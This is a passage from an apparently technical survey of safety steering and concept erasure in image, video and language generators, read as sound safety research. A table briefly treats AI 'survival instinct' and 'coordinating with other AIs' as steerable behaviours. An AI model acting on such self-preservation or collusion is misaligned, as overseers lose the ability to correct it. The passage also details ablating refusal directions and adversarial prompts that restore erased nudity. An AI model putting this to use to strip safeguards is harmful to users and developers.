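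This makes the finding less surprising, since other researchers had already moved steering vectors between language models through fitted maps. It is still useful because the text encoders differ from the source models in design and training. The source model also didn't have to be closely related to the encoder. With ridge regression, directions from Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5 reduced attack success on Z-Image-Turbo to 0.105, 0.108 and 0.101.

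A larger source model didn't help much. On Flux1-Schnell, directions from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved the pictures better but left more of them unsafe, while a larger Qwen model made almost no difference. Poppi and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread safety information over more directions, which would make a single averaged direction less effective.

Separate vectors for sexual content, violence and other categories gave a better trade-off than one general vector, but only when the researchers used the benchmark's category labels to choose the vector. A deployed generator would have to infer the category without those labels.

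### From images to video

The same procedure worked on the video generator Wan2.2. Poppi and colleagues steered its text encoder, UMT5-XXL, and checked four frames from each video generated from 286 unsafe prompts. With Llama 3.1 and the orthogonal map, attack success was about 0.07 at α = 5. They contrast this with about 0.75 at α = −3, but a negative strength pushes the generator toward unsafe content, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.07 is larger than the improvement over the unmodified generator.

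Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, computed a direction inside the part of the model that produces the video. They used only five pairs of prompts for each unwanted concept, such as "Naked woman bathed in warm sunlight" and the same phrase without "naked". The average difference r between the pairs' activations is what they call a refusal vector, although the model doesn't refuse anything. To suppress the concept, they ablate r, with a number λ that sets how much of the component they remove. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W, so they can get the same result by replacing W with

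W(I − λr̂r̂ᵀ)

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1 and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In two dimensions, if r̂ = (1, 0) and λ = 1, this sets the first column of W to zero, and the layer ignores the first coordinate. The change is then part of the model and adds nothing to the cost of generation, which makes the method a form of erasure by editing weights as well as a form of steering.

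The full method first restricts r to directions along which the differences between unsafe and safe prompts vary a lot but unrelated prompts vary little, so that removing nudity doesn't also remove women or faces. This refinement helped, but most of the reduction in unsafe videos came from the plain average. On prompts for pornography, the plain average alone reduced the share of unsafe videos from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the full method reduced it to 13.4%.

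In Open-Sora, the average share of unsafe videos across five kinds of content fell from 48.9% to 12.6%. In a second generator, ZeroScope, it fell from 68.1% to 9.9% on a different set of categories. Facchiano and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a random direction, but the average Fréchet video distance, the video counterpart of FID, hardly changed in either model. General damage to the models therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

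The method was weaker on trademarks, where 33% of Open-Sora's videos still contained protected material. Brands have little in common visually, so one vector may not cover them well. Combining vectors for all five concepts also worsened the video distance on prompts about dangerous actions, from 220.5 to 579.4, which suggests a limit to how many of these edits a generator can handle.

### Where does steering need to act?

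Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether steering the text encoder is enough. Their own method, Conditioned Activation Transport, changes an activation z as follows:

z + α·C(z̄)·(T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over all tokens, and C is a gate that equals 1 if z̄ looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. T is a small neural network trained to move the activation for an unsafe prompt to that of its safe partner, and to leave activations for safe prompts unchanged. Training T to leave safe prompts alone can make the gate unnecessary, and the best version for Z-Image didn't use one.

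They applied the method to the text encoder, the image-producing backbone or both. The table shows attack success on held-out prompts.

| Part steered | Z-Image (%) | Infinity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| Text encoder | 2.2 | 30.4 |
| Image backbone | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| Both | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that robust safety requires steering both parts. This is true of Infinity, but on Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone gave the lowest attack success rate, with almost the same CLIP similarity. The test set appears to have had about 230 prompts, so the difference between 2.2% and 7.0% is roughly 11 prompts. On Infinity, all three versions used the same gate and strength, and steering only the text encoder might have worked better at a higher strength.

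These results are consistent with Poppi and colleagues' success with the text encoder of Z-Image-Turbo, but they also suggest that the same approach could fail on an autoregressive generator. Poppi and colleagues did not test any generators of that kind.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered at three places inside Flux1-Dev, whose denoiser is a diffusion transformer. The denoiser's early blocks keep text and image tokens in two streams that exchange information, and its later blocks process them in a single stream. To steer, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. They fitted each autoencoder on six categories of harm and adapted it to a seventh, sexual content, so "transfer" in their work means transfer between kinds of harm.

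They generated ten pictures per prompt. The unsteered figures in the table come from their main experiment.

| Place steered | Unsafe pictures (%) | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 54.0 |
| Text encoder | 20.5 | 56.0 |
| Two-stream blocks | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Single-stream blocks | 24.4 | 60.1 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the two-stream blocks, in the middle of the generation process, are the most reliable place to steer. But steering there beat steering the text encoder by only 1.6 points, and steering at any of the three places did not reduce the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture. Steering the two-stream blocks also changed the pictures more, with an FID of 6.4 compared with 1.4 for the text encoder.

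The full system, which automatically chooses the location and type of steering, did much better, reducing unsafe pictures to 11.5% and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture to 38.0%. Most of its benefit must therefore come from something the comparison of steering locations doesn't measure.

Text tokens continue to influence the picture inside the image backbone, so the contrast between text encoder and backbone may also be too simple. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied generators that developers had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. They froze the original generator and added fixed vectors to its activations, chosen so that its predictions matched those of the improved version. Using the same vectors for every prompt recovered 90% to 96% of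 the improvement in six image models.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the researchers then made the image tokens attend to text tokens from the unsteered model instead of the steered ones. Most of the gains in spelling and predicted human preference disappeared, so the vectors had worked mainly through the text tokens inside the diffusion transformer. Adding a trained token to the prompt recovered only 7% to 32% of the gains in the same model family. The rewards concerned image quality, not safety, but the results suggest that a safety vector might work better on the text tokens inside the denoiser than in the text encoder.

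### Limits of a single vector

Meral and colleagues also compared their fitted vectors with the usual difference of means between the improved generator and the original. In the six image models, the difference-of-means vectors recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement. For spelling, the useful part of the fitted vector was almost entirely at right angles to the difference-of-means vector.

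Poppi and colleagues' comparison uses a native direction that is also a difference of means, so it may fall well short of the best fixed vector for the generator. A direction from a language model could match it and still leave considerable room for improvement.

A fixed vector may also be poor at adjusting the strength of a visual concept. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) prompted Flux1-Schnell for five ordered versions of a feature, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the middle versions didn't lie on the straight line between the two extremes. When the researchers steered along that line, the picture tended to keep its original feature and then jump to the other extreme.

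They replaced the line with a curve γ, fitted to all five versions. An encoder e estimates where an activation x lies along the curve, and steering moves it a distance α further:

x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, this is the same as adding a fixed vector, but if γ is curved, the direction of the change depends on the starting point. On Flux1-Schnell, FID fell from 47.9 with a fixed vector to 28.6 with the curve. The same curve worked unchanged on Flux1-Dev, a closely related generator, so some learned controls can transfer between image models without a fitted map.

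Butt and colleagues didn't test harmful content. If violence or nudity behaves like the visual concepts they did test, a safety direction applied at moderate strength might leave one picture fully unsafe and completely change another, instead of making both somewhat milder. The attack success rate averaged over thousands of prompts could still fall smoothly as the strength increases, which would hide these abrupt changes in individual pictures.

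## Does concept erasure carry over to newer image generators and to music?

Most steering methods run alongside a generator, so whoever operates the model can switch them off. Concept erasure usually changes the model's weights, so any copy of the model includes the change. Researchers developed the best-known erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but newer generators process prompts and produce images differently.

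### Two founding methods

Retraining an image generator on filtered pictures to remove a concept takes a lot of compute and may leave much of the concept behind. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 spent 150,000 GPU-hours training it on data filtered to exclude explicit images. On 4,703 inappropriate prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that takes far less compute and needs only the concept's name.

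ESD uses two copies of the denoiser and freezes one of them. The frozen copy predicts the noise in a partly denoised picture x twice, once with the concept c as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions shows how the concept would change the picture. ESD reverses that change:

target = ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here ε is the predicted noise, and η sets the strength. The other copy learns to predict this target when its prompt is c. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full training loss, which is the squared distance between that copy's prediction and the target.

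Suppose the frozen copy predicts 2 for one pixel without a prompt and 3 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The concept adds 1, so with η = 1 the target is 2 − 1 = 1. The prompt now shifts the prediction by the same amount as before, but away from Van Gogh's style.

The effect of concept erasure depends on which weights training changes. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared pictures of a car made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, through which regions of the picture exchange information, contributed either way. They therefore recommend training only the cross-attention layers to erase an artist's style, and the other layers to erase nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

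The second method calculates new weights directly, without training. It edits the matrices W that turn the text vector c for a prompt word into a key and a value for cross-attention. The key affects which regions of the picture attend to the word, and the value is the information they receive from it. An earlier method, called TIME, uses the simplest version of the formula and chooses the W that minimizes

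Σ‖Wc − v*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term moves the output for each edited concept toward a harmless target v*. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. If W is a single number, with c = 1, a target of 0, an old weight of 1 and λ = 0.1, the expression is W² + 0.1(W − 1)². It is smallest at W = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the edit removes about 91% of the original output. With λ = 1, the new weight would be 0.5, and the edit would remove half.

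In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) replaced the second term with one that protects a chosen list of concepts. Their method, UCE, includes TIME as a special case. To erase an artist's style, they set the target to the old output for "art", and for nudity they used the output for an empty prompt. An edit takes less than a minute. UCE can erase many concepts at once, but not an unlimited number. Erasing 100 artists lowered CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100) only from 31.3 to 30.1, while erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and raised FID from 14.5 to 72.4.

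### What changed in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. Training mixes a picture x₀ with noise x₁,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points in a straight line from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows the velocity backward. If a pixel is 2 in the picture and 6 in the noise, the velocity is 4, and halfway along the path the pixel is also 4.

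Newer image generators such as Flux don't have separate cross-attention layers. Flux puts the text and image tokens into one sequence and computes attention over all of them together (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Erased, But Not Forgotten*). It also encodes the prompt with T5, in addition to CLIP. T5's vectors depend more on the whole sentence, so edits that target single words may work poorly. When Jiang and colleagues computed a direction for nudity from pairs of prompts, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were related to nudity, while those in T5's included "matter" and "leader". But T5 must still represent the concept somehow, because Poppi and colleagues made Flux safer by steering T5.

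Researchers disagree about whether these changes rule out the older methods. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules its denoising steps. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves ESD out of its Flux experiments because ESD works on predicted noise. Others have run ESD on Flux. For example, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes methods such as ESD and UCE as "not directly applicable" but reports results for adapted versions.

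The change from noise to velocity is not much of an obstacle, because one determines the other:

noise = x_t + (1 − t) × velocity

In the pixel example, this gives 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The difference between two noise predictions is therefore 1 − t times the difference between the matching velocities, and the ESD target keeps the same form with velocities in place of noise. The conversion changes how much each step counts in the loss, but not which way training pushes the model. The cross-attention layers are harder to replace. Anyone adapting ESD or UCE to Flux has to choose other weights to edit, and different choices can give very different results.

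### How well do the adapted methods work?

The first erasure method built for Flux was *EraseAnything* (2025). It trains LoRA matrices, with one term that reduces attention to the words for the erased concept and a contrastive term meant to protect unrelated concepts. It balances erasure and preservation as two nested optimization problems. Its developers also published code that adapts older methods to Flux, and other researchers have used this code for comparisons.

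*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the studies using the code. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same methods on Flux1-Schnell, while the other three studies in the table used Flux1-Dev.

| Study and measure | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues: exposed body parts | 605 | 506 | 173 | 199 |
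| Sun and colleagues: exposed body parts | 602 | 419 | – | 360 |
| Lee, Kim and Hwang: adversarial prompts yielding nudity (%) | 88.4 | 41.1 | 65.3 | 29.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues: explicit prompts yielding nudity (%) | 44.0 | 21.1 | – | 29.4 |

ESD reduced nudity in all four studies, so it can work with flow matching. But the reduction ranged from 16% to 54%, and the studies disagree on whether EraseAnything is better. All the figures in the first row come from the *EraseAnything* paper, and the method's developers had an interest in it doing well.

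UCE's results vary even more. In the first row, UCE greatly reduced nudity but lowered CLIP similarity from 30.9 to 24.6 and raised FID from 21.3 to 30.7. Lee, Kim and Hwang found a much weaker effect on nudity and no loss of CLIP similarity. A good erasure score for "UCE on Flux" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the researchers edited and how the edit affected other images.

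An older method can also outperform EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux. Concept Ablation, another method from 2023, trains a model to treat the target as a more general concept. In Lee, Kim and Hwang's test, the adapted version left nudity in 11.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for EraseAnything. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues erased 12 kinds of object and found that a classifier still recognized them in 4.2% of pictures after Concept Ablation and 28.8% after EraseAnything.

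Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also erased the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso from Flux, but their classifier never ranked the right artist first, even for images from the unmodified model. Low scores after erasure on this test are therefore weak evidence that a method removes styles.

### Closed-form editing on Flux

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used a different substitute for cross-attention, applying UCE's formula to the embedding layers of Flux's text encoders, where the model first turns prompt tokens into vectors. They also introduced a stricter version whose edits must leave the output for every protected concept exactly the same.

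Suppose the weights are the row (1, 1), the text vector for the concept to keep is (1, 0), and the one for the concept to erase is (1, 1). Their outputs are 1 and 2. Only the second weight can change without affecting the kept concept's output. Setting it to −1 changes the erased concept's output from 2 to 0. The full method also chooses the replacement for the erased concept by projecting its text vector onto a set of safe concepts.

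Across ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognized the target in an average of 90.6% of the unmodified model's pictures, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after the stricter method. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.2 points with UCE and 0.6 points with the stricter method. UCE eliminated five of the objects completely but left golf balls in 76% of pictures, gas pumps in 73% and churches in 63%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the researchers edited attention weights, the classifier still recognized the target in an average of 7.8% of pictures after UCE.

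This is method transfer, since the formula works on a new architecture when applied to different weights. The prompts are probably a favorable test, though. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that existing closed-form edits represent a concept with a few short prompts that name it, and that these edits consistently fail on paraphrases that evoke the concept without naming it. An edit to the embedding layers may share this weakness, because a prompt can describe a golf ball without containing the tokens "golf ball".

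### Changing the velocity during generation

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), the method that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues developed, leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity at each step. It is closer to steering than to ESD, although its developers call it erasure. The model computes the velocity (pointing from noise to picture) for the user's prompt, for the unwanted concept and for a safe anchor, such as "a painting" in place of "a painting by Van Gogh". Subtracting the unwanted velocity from the anchor velocity gives Δv, and

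s = v_user · Δv / ‖Δv‖

measures how far the user's velocity points toward the anchor. If s is below a threshold τ, DVE adds γ(τ − s)Δv/‖Δv‖ to the user's velocity. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The researchers used τ = −15 and γ = 3. Suppose Δv points along (1, 0) and the user's velocity is (−20, 5). Then s = −20, which is 5 below the threshold, so DVE adds 3 × 5 = 15 to the first coordinate and produces (−5, 5). DVE would leave a velocity of (−4, 5) unchanged, because its s of −4 is above the threshold.

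DVE reduced the number of exposed body parts from 605 to 146, while CLIP similarity fell from 30.9 to 30.0 and FID rose from 21.3 to 21.7. DVE's selectivity comes mostly from the threshold. When the researchers added Δv to every picture, with γ = 2, only 22 exposed parts remained, but CLIP similarity fell to 24.8 and FID rose to 41.5. The method also tripled the time per picture, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps reduced the time to 8.6 seconds but left 212 exposed parts.

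Newer training methods can remove more than DVE. Sun and colleagues found 201 exposed parts after DVE on Flux1-Schnell but only 53 after *FlowErase-RL*, which uses reinforcement learning instead of training toward a fixed target. FID and CLIP similarity were slightly better than in the unmodified model. But when the same method erased 12 concepts at once, FID rose from 22.0 to 64.7. Sun and colleagues avoided this by training 12 separate models, then training a single model to imitate whichever one matched the prompt, or the original model for ordinary captions. The resulting model produced 66 exposed parts and had an FID of 21.1. The groups that developed these methods and DVE overlap, so independent tests would be useful.

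### Editing the text encoder once

Lee, Kim and Hwang edited the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux share, then put the edited encoder into Flux without further training. This is a stronger result than transferring only the method, because the fitted weights themselves carry over to Flux.

Their method, HiRM, borrows an idea from language-model unlearning, which is to send a model's activations for unwanted material in random directions. Applying this directly to the encoder's first block suppressed nudity but reduced CLIP similarity from 0.310 to 0.187, probably because the early layers carry features that many concepts share. HiRM still changes only the first block, but it chooses those changes by their effect on the final block. For a prompt containing the concept, it minimizes

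(1/T) Σ‖h_t − k·r_t‖²

where h_t is the final activation for token t, r_t is a random direction of length 1, k sets the length of the target, and T is the number of tokens. A second version replaces the random targets with the activations for a broader or safer concept.

Lee, Kim and Hwang ran several methods on both generators. The table shows how often the generators produced nudity from adversarial prompts and from the 4,703 inappropriate prompts. HiRM is the version with random targets, and Diff-QuickFix is an earlier method that edits the same block of the encoder.

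| Method | Adversarial: Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Flux1-Dev (%) | Inappropriate: Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Flux1-Dev (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 88.4 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| ESD | 79.0 | 41.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 52.6 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| UCE | 6.3 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 6.3 | 57.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| HiRM | 0.0 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

HiRM still partly erased concepts on Flux, but much less effectively than on Stable Diffusion. This is probably because Flux also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM doesn't modify. CLIP similarity, a measure of how well images match their prompts, stayed at 0.308 on Flux and fell from 0.315 to 0.304 on Stable Diffusion. The unchanged score on Flux is good for users, but it may also be a result of the weaker erasure.

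UCE and the two encoder edits, which all change how the generator receives the prompt, did far worse against adversarial prompts on Flux than on Stable Diffusion, while ESD and Concept Ablation, which train the denoiser, did better. On the inappropriate prompts, every method's relative reduction was smaller on Flux, but it shrank less for the denoiser methods. These comparisons reflect more than the change in architecture, because Lee, Kim and Hwang also had to choose which weights ESD and Concept Ablation would train on Flux. The adversarial percentages are consistent with a test of 95 prompts, so the gap between HiRM and ESD on Flux is only about three prompts.

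Combining HiRM's encoder edit with denoiser training worked better than either alone. On the adversarial prompts, adding HiRM's encoder reduced nudity from 41.1% to 12.6% for ESD and from 29.5% to 3.2% for EraseAnything, with almost no change in CLIP similarity. The two approaches therefore seem to block partly different prompts.

### Generators that draw token by token

ESD works on a model's noise prediction or velocity, and autoregressive image generators such as Janus-Pro have neither. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) gives three reasons why diffusion methods fail on these models: they have no cross-attention to edit, they build an image from local patches instead of refining it as a whole, and their language model captures synonyms in detail. In their tests, applying ESD to randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro damaged the images, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts containing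 "naked".

Their method, EAR, trains the model to respond to a prompt for the unwanted concept as it would to a harmless substitute. To cover synonyms, they had several language models write pairs of prompts. EAR adds up the training error within each window of neighboring image tokens and ignores windows whose total is below a threshold, which protects parts of the picture that have little to do with the concept. If two windows have errors of 0.2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, only the second affects the weights. EAR removed the target 79% of the time on average across churches, Van Gogh's style and nudity.

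Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, argue that erasure methods for language models don't carry over directly to autoregressive image generators either. A picture can contain thousands of tokens, and its spatial structure makes sense only when the model decodes them together. A method for one kind of autoregressive image generator also may not suit another. VARE, an earlier method, applies to generators that predict a coarse picture and then finer versions of it, but not to those that predict one patch after another.

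Nevertheless, Obliviate starts from ESD's formula and replaces the noise predictions with next-token logits:

target = z(no prompt) − η[z(concept) − z(no prompt)]

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with logits of (0, 0) without a prompt and (2, 0) with the concept as the prompt. The prompt gives the first token a probability of 88%. With η = 1, the target logits are (−2, 0), which reduce that probability to 12%.

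Shakibania and colleagues made three changes to get this to work. First, they compute both sets of logits after the same partial picture. If each prompt gets its own partial picture, the two sequences diverge, and their logits differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a test on the Coca-Cola brand, using separate partial pictures damaged the model's pictures well before it erased the brand. Second, they train on every token in the sequence at once. This began to erase the brand within 20 training steps, while training on single tokens still had no effect after 40. Third, they match the full probability distribution instead of one "correct" token, because many image tokens are nearly interchangeable.

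On adversarial prompts, Obliviate cut the rate of nudity in images from the generator Liquid from 91.6% to 3.2%. It also reduced brand detections to nearly zero in Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. The formula behind ESD can therefore transfer to a very different kind of generator, even though the original procedure fails. These results cover only pictures, but Liquid and Janus-Pro can also answer in text, and Aerni and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing a concept from a model's pictures may not remove it from its written answers.

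### Music

There is much less evidence for music. *No Encore* (2025) applied existing unlearning methods to a pretrained text-to-music model and presented the results as preliminary. It aimed to let musicians opt out by making the model forget part of its training data without harming the quality of its music. This is unlearning in the strict sense, so it doesn't show whether a method such as ESD could stop a generator from imitating a style learned from many recordings. The image results suggest this would depend on how the music generator works. A diffusion model could use ESD's target almost directly, while a model that predicts audio tokens would probably need changes like Obliviate's.

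### Did the methods erase anything?

With ESD applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model it was designed for, 79.0% of Lee, Kim and Hwang's adversarial prompts still produced nudity. This is evidence against the earlier claim by ESD's designers, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, that users couldn't circumvent it even with access to the model's weights.

Jiang and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Flux, including ESD at two strengths. The table shows how often the models produced the erased content without any attack.

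| Method | Nudity (%) | Violence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| ESD | 21.1 | 54.9 |
| ESD, stronger | 14.7 | 58.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.1 | 64.7 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 53.2 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 53.6 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 61.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 48.5 |

None of the methods came close to removing violence, and EAP had no measurable effect on nudity. Violence may be harder to erase because it covers many kinds of scenes that look very different. Under the strongest attack in the study, between 72% and 99% of the nudity prompts produced nudity again, depending on the erasure method.

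Jiang and colleagues conclude that erasure on Flux suppresses only surface signals. They found that the erased models attend less to the words for the concept but largely retain the ability to draw it. The attack results support this indirectly, since they measure how easily a concept comes back rather than how much of it the model retained.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work. It might interfere with how a prompt guides the model toward a concept, or it might make the model less likely to produce the concept under any circumstances. These are hard to tell apart with text prompts alone, so the paper also tests erased models in other ways, such as giving them visual context. ESD's loss directly changes only the prediction for a prompt that names the concept, so any wider effect depends on training changing weights that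 the model also uses without such a prompt.

An edit to the text encoder can move to any generator that uses the same encoder because it doesn't depend on the image network, but it can't remove anything that network has learned. Suppose an encoder turns "naked" into the vector (1, 0), and the image network turns (1, 0) into a nude figure. HiRM, which edits the text encoder, changes what the encoder produces for "naked", but not what the image network does with (1, 0). Another source of similar information, such as T5 in Flux, may still cause the network to generate the concept.

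DVE also depends on the model still representing the unwanted concept, because it computes the velocity for that concept and subtracts it to move away from the concept. If the concept had been fully removed from the model, there would be no useful velocity to subtract.

This may not matter much for a company that runs a generator on its own servers, since users can't replace the text encoder or turn off the velocity correction. Lee, Kim and Hwang say HiRM is meant for this kind of use. It matters more when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone could put the original CLIP encoder back.

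## Do steering vectors carry over between different kinds of language model?

When a method is moved from text to images, the architecture usually changes too, so either change could cause a failure. Researchers can study the effect of architecture alone by comparing text models with different architectures. Most studies have fitted a new steering vector for each model, which tests whether the method transfers. A few have tried to use a vector from one model in another.

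### Refusal in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model fills in blanks using the text on both sides, so a refusal signal can appear in places where an autoregressive model has none.

In an autoregressive model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Chat software puts the same formatting markers before every request, so the activations at those markers are identical whatever the user asks. A steering vector computed there by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones is therefore exactly zero. In a masked diffusion model, activations can also depend on later tokens, so the same markers can carry information about the request.

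*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* computed refusal directions at markers before and after the request. The table shows the results of ablating each direction on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal phrase, unmodified (%) | Direction from before the request (%) | From after it (%) | Rated safe, unmodified (%) | Direction from before the request (%) | From after it (%) |
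|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 97 | 4 | 0 | 99 | 19 | 16 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98 | 6 | 7 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| MMaDA | 26 | 12 | 16 | 50 | 25 | 31 |

Both positions gave directions that refusal depends on, at least in the two LLaDA models. MMaDA provides weaker evidence because it refused only about a quarter of the requests before the intervention. The comparison did not include a random direction, so general damage to the model could also explain the effect. This is less likely in LLaDA, where the effect was concentrated in certain layers and positions.

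Like the earlier work on cones of refusal directions, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that several distinct directions were each about equally effective at controlling refusals that come from safety training. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts.

The LLaDA direction also worked across languages. Ablating the English direction reduced the share of answers with refusal phrases from 97% to 1% on Chinese translations of the requests. Ablating a direction chosen with Chinese prompts reduced it from 86% to 3% on the English originals. Elsewhere the paper gives 97% as the English baseline, so it may have swapped the two baselines, but the effect is large either way.

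Interventions in the first denoising steps produced most of the effect. Those confined to the last few steps did little, because most of the words are fixed by then.

In *ILRR*, Avrahami and Nachmani (2026) steer LLaDA toward the sentiment of a reference text. At each step, they blank out the reference to the same extent as the answer, run both through the model, and move the answer's activations toward the reference's. They first average the activations over neighboring tokens so that the general tone carries over more than the exact words. This method beat other control methods that use similar amounts of computation by 10 to 60 points.

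### Steering combined with remasking

In a diffusion language model, steering the positions that are still blank can't correct harmful words the model has already filled in. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tracked tokens in LLaDA whose activations pointed strongly toward harm when the model chose them. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens still had activations pointing strongly toward harm 32 steps later.

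Their defense therefore combines steering with remasking, which turns filled positions back into blanks. At each step, it projects the average activation of the filled positions onto a harm direction. The resulting score s sets the steering strength:

g = min(1, max(0, (s − τ)/δ))

The defense adds a safety vector, scaled by g and a fixed constant, to the positions that are still blank. With τ = 2 and δ = 4, a score of 1 gives no steering, a score of 3 gives a quarter of full strength, and any score above 6 gives full strength. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the answer. If the classifier flags the answer as unsafe, the defense blanks the whole block and part of the prompt, and the model fills them in again with steering.

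The defense lowered the average success rate of three kinds of attack on LLaDA-8B from 41.4% to 22.7% on one benchmark. It nearly eliminated the simplest attack, whose success rate fell from 32.7% to 0.7%. But an attack designed for diffusion models still succeeded 63.4% of the time, down from 85.5%.

The defense helped much less on Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. It lowered average attack success from 18.5% to 17.3%, while a written safety reminder lowered it to 15.8%. On LLaDA-8B, the same reminder raised attack success to 50.7%. Two models that generate text in the same way can therefore need different defenses.

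### What does a failed copy show?

Ablating LLaDA's refusal direction, unchanged, in the autoregressive model Llama 3 8B had no measurable effect on refusal phrases or safety ratings. The researchers concluded that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models. Llama 3 does have its own refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found.

A steering vector from one model need not work in another, even if the two behave identically, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. Suppose one model represents harm in its first coordinate and formality in its second, while another does the reverse. The harm direction is then (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, so ablating (1, 0) in the second removes formality and leaves harm unchanged.

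Activations in LLaDA-8B and Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.016 (1/√4096), and ablating one hardly affects the other. Because the two models were trained separately, we would expect a direction copied from one to the other to fail whether or not they represent harm in a similar way. Copying would be more informative between an autoregressive model and a diffusion model converted from it, like those in the LLaDA2.0 project, because the diffusion model starts from the autoregressive model's weights.

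In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and added them to Llama 2 7B, either unchanged or after applying a fitted linear map. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 assigned to the answer matching each concept in two-choice questions.

| Concept | No vector (%) | Native (%) | Mapped (%) | Copied unchanged (%) |
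|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 74.2 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 44.6 |
| Accepting correction | 63.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 56.0 |
| Survival instinct | 33.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 28.2 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 30.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 48.2 |

The copied vectors failed in the same pair of models where the mapped vectors succeeded. The apparent gain in the last row is probably not a success, since a model choosing at random would score 50%. A random map also gave results near 50%. The obvious next test for LLaDA is to fit a map to Llama 3 before transferring the direction.

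### How much survives a fitted map?

The near-perfect match between the mapped and native vectors is partly built into the method. Huang and colleagues fitted their map T by least squares on the same texts from which they computed the vectors. If T turns each source activation h into its target counterpart k, it must also turn the source vector into the native one:

mean(h⁺ − h⁻)T = mean(h⁺T − h⁻T) = mean(k⁺ − k⁻)

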